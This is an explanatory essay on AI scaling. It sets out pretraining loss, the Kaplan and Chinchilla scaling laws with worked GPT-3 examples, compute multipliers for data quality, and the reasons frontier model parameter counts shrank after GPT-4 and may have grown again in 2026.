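# Pretraining compute or better data: what will drive the next gains in AI model capability

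## Pretraining, post-training and the scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies that build these models can improve them in four ways. They can use more computing power in the first stage of training, use better text in that stage, train the model further afterwards, or find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Anyone paying for a data centre or trying to forecast how capable AI will become has reason to ask which of these produced the gains since 2020 and which will produce the next ones.

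### Next-token prediction and the loss

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Developers gather a very large body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He thinks the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

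Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, on average. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and, using invented numbers, the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, 3.07, is the loss on this sentence. If the model raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss would fall to 2.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

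Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 21.5. The model's prediction of each token is therefore, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens.

The number depends on how the text is split. Suppose another developer's tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) treats "really like" as a single token. The probability of that token is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, the sentence now has two predictions instead of three, and the average rises to 4.61, even though the model's knowledge of English hasn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this as one of two obvious problems with the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Different tokenizers, training methods and datasets give different scores, so losses from two companies are hard to compare. Comparisons are much more reliable within one company, on one fixed set of held-out text.

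### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. That is enough to do some tasks well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly when given only an instruction and 71.2% when the prompt also included worked examples.

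Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. Its two main parts are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of the behaviour they want, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Brown and colleagues. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, come mostly from RL.

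Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it, but this is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the boundary. A product can get much better while its base model's loss stays the same. Mowshowitz also complains that a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture".

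### Six operations per parameter per token

Comparing training runs requires a common unit of effort, and the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a shortcut for counting them. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the so-called backward pass, takes about twice as much again. That gives six operations per parameter per token, or

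C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiplied 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, but they put attention at less than a tenth of the total in most such models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a fuller count for six models and found ratios between the two of 0.99 to 1.10. For a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the parameter count should include only the active ones.

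Under this rule, ten times the compute can train a model ten times larger on the same amount of text, a model of the same size on ten times as much text, or anything in between. The literature on scaling laws developed around the question of how to split compute between model size and data.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and tested them on 660 million held-out tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves, and each doubling of the parameters multiplied it by about 0.95 when there was plenty of training text.

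The recommended split of a compute budget favored model size over data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. A lab with ten times the compute would therefore make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as many tokens. Large models learned more from each token, so labs were advised to build very large ones and stop training them well before they stopped improving.

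Developers followed it and built larger models. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Next came Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), which was three times the size of GPT-3. All four models trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurement with more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with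 the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the runs together. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. Partway through such a run, before the rate has come down, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length. This made shorter runs look less effective than they were and tilted the recommendation towards larger models. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 models were also small, many under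 100 million parameters. The relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so extrapolating from small runs leads to models that are too big.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, against 54.4%. The new rule may not explain all of the gain, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a modified tokenizer and a slightly different mix of text. They also acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. In a smaller but more closely matched experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of the size their method recommended, 2.8 billion parameters,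 outperformed one of the size that followed from the 2020 paper, 4.74 billion.

A split of training compute between model size and data is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The rule of thumb from scaling-law research is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio of one to two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was. The 20-token ratio accounts only for training compute, so developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run.

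### The formula, with GPT-3 as the example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

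For GPT-3, the parameter count of 175 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 6,650, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.06. Its 300 billion training tokens raised to the power 0.28 is about 1,635, which makes the data term 0.25. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00, so about four-fifths of the loss that GPT-3 could in principle have avoided came from too little text. The table shows how each term would change with further tenfold increases in parameters or tokens while the other stays fixed.

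| Multiple of GPT-3's level | Parameter term | Saved by the last step | Data term | Saved by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | | 0.251 | |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Giving GPT-3 ten times the parameters would lower its loss by about 0.03, and training it on ten times the tokens would lower it by about 0.12. Both changes require the same amount of compute. Even infinitely many parameters would lower the loss by only 0.06, half as much as ten times the tokens.

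The columns also show that, under this power law, every tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the data term by the same fraction, 10^−0.28 or about 0.52. Each step removes about half of what remains, so the absolute reductions in loss shrink from 0.119 to 0.063 to 0.033. The law therefore predicts that the loss curve will flatten on a chart with linear axes even when pretraining is working normally, and anyone arguing that pretraining has stalled needs to show losses above the predicted curve. The formula doesn't measure how much a reduction of 0.03 helps a user. Brown and colleagues noted that loss tracks performance on many tasks well. Raschka finds it fascinating that it still does, given that predicting a token is different from completing a task.

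The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts, and refitted the formula. They found two faults. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. And the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points where it should have summed them; the original team confirmed this. One symptom had been in plain view, since the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter while Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected version is

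L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the 20. For GPT-3 it gives a parameter term of 0.06 again but a data term of only 0.13. Ten times the tokens then saves about 0.075 and ten times the parameters still about 0.03. The direction of the advice survives and its strength drops by a good third.

Other formulas may fit better still. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but combines the two terms as the 2020 paper did. On one full set of runs, this cut prediction error by about two thirds when extrapolating in model size and by more than half when extrapolating in data, though it helped little at the points farthest from the fitted range. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out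 the details needed to check them. GPT-3 and its immediate successors do seem to have had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, but predictions from scaling laws don't look reliable to the second decimal place.

### Putting data and compute on one scale

Better data and more compute both lower the loss, and the compute multiplier puts their effects on the same scale. It is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one's result. If a base model trained on carefully chosen text reaches a certain score with 10²³ FLOP, and one trained on the old text needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same score, the better data has a multiplier of 3 at that score.

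To measure a compute multiplier, a researcher trains several models with the old method at different levels of compute, does the same with the new method, and plots loss against compute for each. The researcher then compares how much compute the two methods need to reach the same loss. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change in how a model encodes the positions of tokens, joins the measured points with straight lines and uses them to estimate the compute at which the old design would reach the new design's loss. The true curve lies below a straight line drawn between two distant points, so if the runs are too far apart in compute, the old method looks worse than it is and the multiplier comes out too high.

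Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a difference in the second decimal place of the loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated passages in the training text raised the loss by only 2 to 4%, but this was equivalent to losing 19 to 33% of the training compute.

Suppose a lab had kept to 300 billion tokens and tried to match Chinchilla's loss by adding parameters alone. With the corrected constants, it would need a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and some 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The switch to more tokens therefore had a compute multiplier of about 7. With the original rounded constants, the lab could never match Chinchilla's loss, so the multiplier would be infinite. Its data term alone would be 0.251, while Chinchilla's two terms add up to 0.247.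 Even the estimate of 7 relies on applying the formula to a model with far fewer tokens than parameters, where Besiroglu and colleagues found that it performs badly. Compute multipliers become less reliable the further they are from actual training runs.

Gains from post-training can also be measured in pretraining compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) compares a model that has received some enhancement with a larger model that has not, and uses the gap in training compute to calculate a "compute-equivalent gain". This gain has a meaningful value only on tasks where the larger model can reach the same score with a feasible amount of pretraining.

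### Where compute and data quality overlap

Even with a shared unit, compute and data are hard to compare, partly because they are not separate inputs. Under the 6ND rule, training compute depends partly on the number of tokens, and how much a model learns from those tokens depends on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected in 2022 that larger datasets would help only if the text was of high quality. Later work by Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that higher-quality data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Better data therefore changes how a lab should divide its compute between model size and tokens, as well as how much capability it gets from that compute.

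Making better text also takes compute, so some of what is counted as "data quality" is compute that the lab used before pretraining began. A model that reads text without learning from it performs about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a developer wants 1.4 trillion good tokens for a model the size of Chinchilla and keeps one token in ten from the web. A filter with 1 billion parameters must then read 14 trillion tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 5% of the compute used in the training run. Rewriting the 1.4 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7%, counting both the reading and the writing. A 70-billion-parameter model would need ten times as much compute for the rewriting, about two thirds of the amount used in the training run. A developer can spread this compute over several models by training them on the same text, but the experiments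 needed to find a good filter take additional compute.

The choice of test also makes the comparison harder. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on text unlike the training data was higher by a roughly constant amount, but otherwise improved in line with the loss on familiar text. A developer can therefore lower the loss on a given test just by moving the training mix closer to it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies this idea by selecting training documents that resemble the benchmark questions. The version aimed directly at the evaluation benchmarks had the highest average compute multiplier of the methods compared.

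The paper also reports figures for a more general filter, DCLM-Baseline. Compared with unfiltered text from one web collection, the filter's multiplier was 10.2 on one benchmark and 1.0, or no gain, on another. On a different collection, the multipliers ranged from 0.9 to 3.3. A claim that better data is "worth" three or ten times the compute therefore means little unless one knows which benchmark was used and what text was filtered.

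## Why parameter counts stopped rising tenfold after GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's early language models grew more than tenfold from one generation to the next. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably had about 1.8 trillion. If parameter counts had kept growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the leading models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that those models had no more than about 400 billion.

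| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | about 280 billion (leak) | estimated |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | unknown | estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | unknown | estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | disclosed |
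| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | unknown | estimated, very uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 10 trillion | unknown | rumoured |

The DeepSeek figures come from the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). K3's total parameter count comes from an announcement by Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its active parameter count comes from Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

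GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, so Erdil estimated model sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of what it costs to run Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, within a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens a second and $15, so he guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

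These estimates depend on profit margins that outsiders can only guess at. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimated GPT-4o's size from how many obscure facts it could reproduce, and initially put it at 720 billion parameters. Even that would be less than half the size of GPT-4. The open models are firmer evidence that models shrank, because anyone can count their parameters. Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion and Llama 3.3 had 70 billion, and Erdil notes that both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

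Frontier model sizes rose until GPT-4, fell by most of an order of magnitude and then rose again, but averages over several years hide these changes. For example, BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate from the analyst firm Omdia that frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021.

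### The correction towards tokens

The Chinchilla result raised the compute needed for a tenfold increase in parameters. Under the 2020 scaling law, with its exponent of 0.73, a model ten times larger needed about 23 times the compute, while under Chinchilla's exponent of 0.5 it needs 100 times. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size takes 2.2 years under the old rule and 3.2 years under the new one.

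That explains slower growth, but not why models got smaller after GPT-4. GPT-4 may already have corrected the shortage of training data per parameter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters could have been trained on only about one token per parameter, fewer than GPT-3. But leaked accounts from 2023, which OpenAI has never confirmed, describe a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters. Such a model could have been trained on some 12 trillion tokens, or about 43 per active parameter.

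If the leak is right, the total number of parameters rose tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the number used on each token rose only 1.6-fold. Erdil counts the switch to the Chinchilla scaling rule among the causes of the later shrinkage. It probably was a cause for developers who had still been following the older rule, but Erdil also points out that the switch can only happen once.

### The cost of serving

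A company also has to run the model for its customers, a cost that Chinchilla's rule leaves out. Demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Erdil puts this first among the causes he gives.

Training a dense model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Generating 100 trillion tokens with it, at two operations per parameter per token, takes another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the training took. If the service has a billion users, 100 trillion tokens is 100,000 per user, which a heavy user of a reasoning model can get through in a few days.

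A smaller model can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger one if it is trained on more text. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the number of tokens it would need. The compute figures below are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Training | Training plus 100 trillion tokens served | Training plus 1,000 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
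| 600 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 | 2.6 | 13.4 |
| 400 billion | 92 trillion | 2.2 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| 300 billion | 231 trillion | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.2 |

The 600-billion-parameter model costs 19% more to train, and the developer recovers the difference after serving about 28 trillion tokens. At 100 trillion served tokens, it saves 18% of the total cost of training and serving. At 1,000 trillion, the 400-billion-parameter model cuts the total cost in half. Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal to save on serving.

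Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023) worked this out in general form in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They fixed the model's quality and the expected demand, then looked for the number of parameters and training tokens that minimized total cost. They found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than would be optimal under Chinchilla's rule. They also trained 47 models to test the formula, and quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

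Developers did behave this way. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained with more compute than Llama 2 70B but is the same size. In April 2023, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had come to a dead end.

But the table also shows how far overtraining can go. Below about 160 billion parameters, no amount of text would bring the model to the loss of the 1-trillion one, and a 200-billion model would need nearly 4,000 trillion tokens. Serving costs can justify a model of half or a third of the compute-optimal size. They don't on their own get anyone from 1.8 trillion parameters to 200 billion, unless the developer also has better data, a better design or a larger model to learn from. (The formula describes dense models, so it fits GPT-4 only loosely.)

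### Memory and bandwidth

Operation counts leave out the time chips spend reading the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, which is often longer than the time spent on arithmetic. One H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.8 terabytes a second. A standard server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes and can read about 38 terabytes a second.

A dense model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, nearly fills that server. Reading all the parameters once takes 26 milliseconds, so each user can get at most about 38 tokens a second unless the model predicts several tokens at once. A 200-billion-parameter model on the same server could reach 190. GPT-4o generates 100 to 150 tokens a second, which is above the first limit but below the second.

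The memory must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in every open conversation. A larger model leaves less room for this cache, so the server can handle fewer users at once and each user has to pay for more of the hardware. DeepSeek designed V4 Pro to need a smaller cache. At a context of one million tokens, V4 Pro's cache is 10% the size of its predecessor V3.2's, and the model does 27% as much arithmetic per token, even though it has more active parameters.

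Two further changes relaxed the limit. Developers began storing parameters in four bits instead of eight or sixteen, as Moonshot does with K3. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which is still too much for the eight-chip server. Chip makers also began linking many more chips into one fast system, and Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more chips. Nvidia's GB300 rack links 72 chips with about 20 terabytes of memory in total. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill half of that memory. In 2023, the same model would have needed about sixteen servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips, connected by much slower links.

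I would expect this to be a temporary cause, then, and a fairly strong one while it lasted.

### Mixture of experts and the two meanings of size

A mixture of experts splits parts of the network into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active. Those figures imply about 5.7 billion parameters per expert and 1.7 billion that every token shares. Mixtral needs as much memory as a dense 47-billion-parameter model but only as much computation as a 13-billion one, and according to the guide, its quality matches that of the dense Llama 2 70B.

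The saving in arithmetic doesn't carry over to memory traffic. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but a server processes many users' tokens together, and these go to different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 256 tokens uses about 99% of the experts, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model from memory. Active parameters therefore determine most of the cost of training and of reading prompts, while total parameters matter more for generating text.

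Whether models have grown since GPT-3 depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only those active for each token. K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but does less arithmetic per token. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter and 21 per total parameter, the latter almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio. By the 6ND rule, using active parameters, that run took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4 probably took for a similar total size.

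Total and active parameter counts also matter for different abilities. Across the mixture-of-experts models Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge and active parameters 41%. Similarly, in DeepSeek's own comparison, the smaller V4 Flash does worse than V4 Pro on knowledge but roughly matches it on reasoning when it is allowed more reasoning tokens. A mixture of experts is therefore a reason for active counts to fall and total counts to rise, so it can't have caused a drop in total size.

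### Distillation into smaller models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The simplest method is to train the small model on text the large one generates. More elaborate methods use the probabilities the large model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it outputs. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models, though neither company has said so. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to the distillation of better and better frontier models into "mini" versions.

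Small models have improved. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction. The 2022 figure looks wrong, since Chinchilla scored 67.6% that year with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, still large for two years. Better training text and longer training probably explain some of it.

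Distillation can make a small model reason like a large one, but it apparently can't make it know as many facts. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and confirmed one of its main results under every variation they tried: among open models of a given size, recall of rare facts did not improve between 2023 and April 2026.

Distillation also requires a large model for the small one to learn from. It explains why the models on sale were small, but not why the largest models companies trained, including those kept for internal use, stopped growing tenfold.

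### Clusters, and the demands of RL

Parameter counts stopped rising tenfold partly because AI companies didn't have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year. Such a run would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model ten times larger than GPT-4 would need a hundred times the compute, or about 800,000 H100 chips running for months.

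He also calculated that multiplying compute by a hundred every two years would require ten times the capacity every year, which he considered unrealistic. OpenAI did pretrain a bigger model, GPT-4.5, which was poorly received. It then used less training compute for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Limited cluster capacity is a good explanation for why no 10-trillion-parameter model appeared in 2024 or 2025, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's size, since OpenAI had far more compute in 2024 than when it trained GPT-4.

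RL gave developers another reason to keep models small. A model learning by RL has to write out its attempts, one token at a time, before training can adjust it. Suppose each attempt is 200,000 tokens long and a run has 1,000 rounds, each of which starts only when the last one finishes. At 38 tokens a second, the limit for the 1-trillion-parameter model above, the writing alone takes 60 days. A smaller model that writes 190 tokens a second takes 12 days. Developers can overlap the rounds to some extent, but the smaller model still completes several times as many attempts on the same hardware.

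According to a comment under *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, RL on long chains of thought was the main constraint on the size of 2025 models, and it limited total parameters more than active ones because generation depends on memory. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, four months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so this kind of RL is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4o's size. It better explains why models stayed small afterwards. Erdil made the related point that generating tokens at reading speed is no longer fast enough for customers if a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for each one they see.

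Of these causes, serving cost and memory best fit the timing of the 2023–2024 drop in parameter counts. Distillation let developers shrink models without losing much quality. The other causes mainly slowed the growth of the largest models.

### Whether growth resumed in 2026

Parameter counts stopped rising tenfold among open models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1.6 times GPT-4's estimated total, and Kimi describes it as the first open model of that size. Closed models have only estimated counts, and the estimates differ widely.

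The figure of 10 trillion parameters for GPT-6 Astra comes from leaks. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeats it from posts on X and compares it with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which would make Astra 5.6 times larger. The article also repeated a prediction that Astra would come out in August, but APXML's directory entry *GPT-6 Astra* gives the release date as September 4 and lists the parameter count as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, among other things, but doesn't give a size. In late August, the research firm SemiAnalysis was still writing of "future 10–20 trillion parameter models", as quoted on the tracking page *GPT 6*.

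Training compute offers a partly independent check on the rumoured size. Our World in Data gives Epoch AI's estimate for Astra as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest in the database and some 47 times GPT-4's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes the estimate plausible. If size grows as the square root of compute, Astra would be 6.9 times as large as GPT-4, or about 12 trillion parameters. If half the compute went into RL, the multiple falls to 4.8 and the size to just under 9 trillion. The rumoured size is within that range. But the calculation assumes that OpenAI kept GPT-4's ratio of total to active parameters and didn't overtrain Astra any more than GPT-4, and neither is known.

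*Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of chips. The same square-root rule then gives nearly 13 trillion parameters, about 7 times GPT-4. The comment on RL uses a different method and estimates that the compute-optimal size for 2025 hardware is about 1 trillion active parameters. That would mean 6.4 trillion parameters in total (3.6 times GPT-4) at GPT-4's leaked ratio of total to active parameters, or 27 trillion (15 times GPT-4) at K3's ratio.

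Mythos's price doesn't narrow down its size much. The commenter estimates that a model with 1 trillion active parameters could sell for about $2.60 per million input tokens, and Anthropic was quoting $25 for Mythos. At that rate, $25 would imply almost 10 trillion active parameters. The commenter sensibly rejects that inference because a company with the best model can charge well above cost, so the price gives a rough upper limit on the model's size but no lower limit.

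Benjamin and Lawrence found that Li's estimates of undisclosed model sizes, based on knowledge tests, were far too high for high-scoring models. Li had fitted a line through the scores of 89 open models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The scoring gave −1 for a wrong answer, but the code then raised any negative average on a group of questions to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly. Scores therefore seemed to rise too slowly with size, so the line matched high scores to models that were too large. About a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers.

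Correcting both faults lowers the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters and puts Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 is roughly 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence treat the change as evidence against the original method rather than as a measurement of model size. Li's revised paper gives an uncertainty of about a factor of three in either direction. Still, the corrected figures are a reason to doubt that models much larger than GPT-4 were common before Mythos and Astra.

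They also bear on two forecasts that Erdil made in December 2024. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That now looks about a year too early, although secrecy about parameter counts makes it impossible to confirm. He also gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release, which cannot be judged yet. If Astra has 10 trillion parameters, frontier models have grown about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-4, compared with 2.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Measured from GPT-4o's 200 billion, the increase would be fiftyfold in little more than two years.

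Customers still notice the cost of the largest models. Willison (2026) reproduces billing data from the payment-card company Ramp that shows business spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, the general-release model of the Mythos class, accounted for 8.0% of the spending, and the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%. Fable's share of the tokens was even smaller because each of its tokens costs more.

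## GPT-4.5 and what ten times more pretraining compute bought

OpenAI had already struggled to sell a very large model in 2025. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February and cut off developers' access less than five months later. GPT-4.5 is still the clearest public test of scaling up pretraining alone, because it was trained with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and none of the RL that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

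### The run and its results

*Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two ways of improving models, reasoning and "unsupervised learning", which is OpenAI's term for what a model learns in pretraining. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up unsupervised learning with more compute and data, along with unspecified changes to the architecture and optimizer. According to the system card, a safety report published the same day (OpenAI, 2025), the model also received post-training similar to GPT-4o's, including fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

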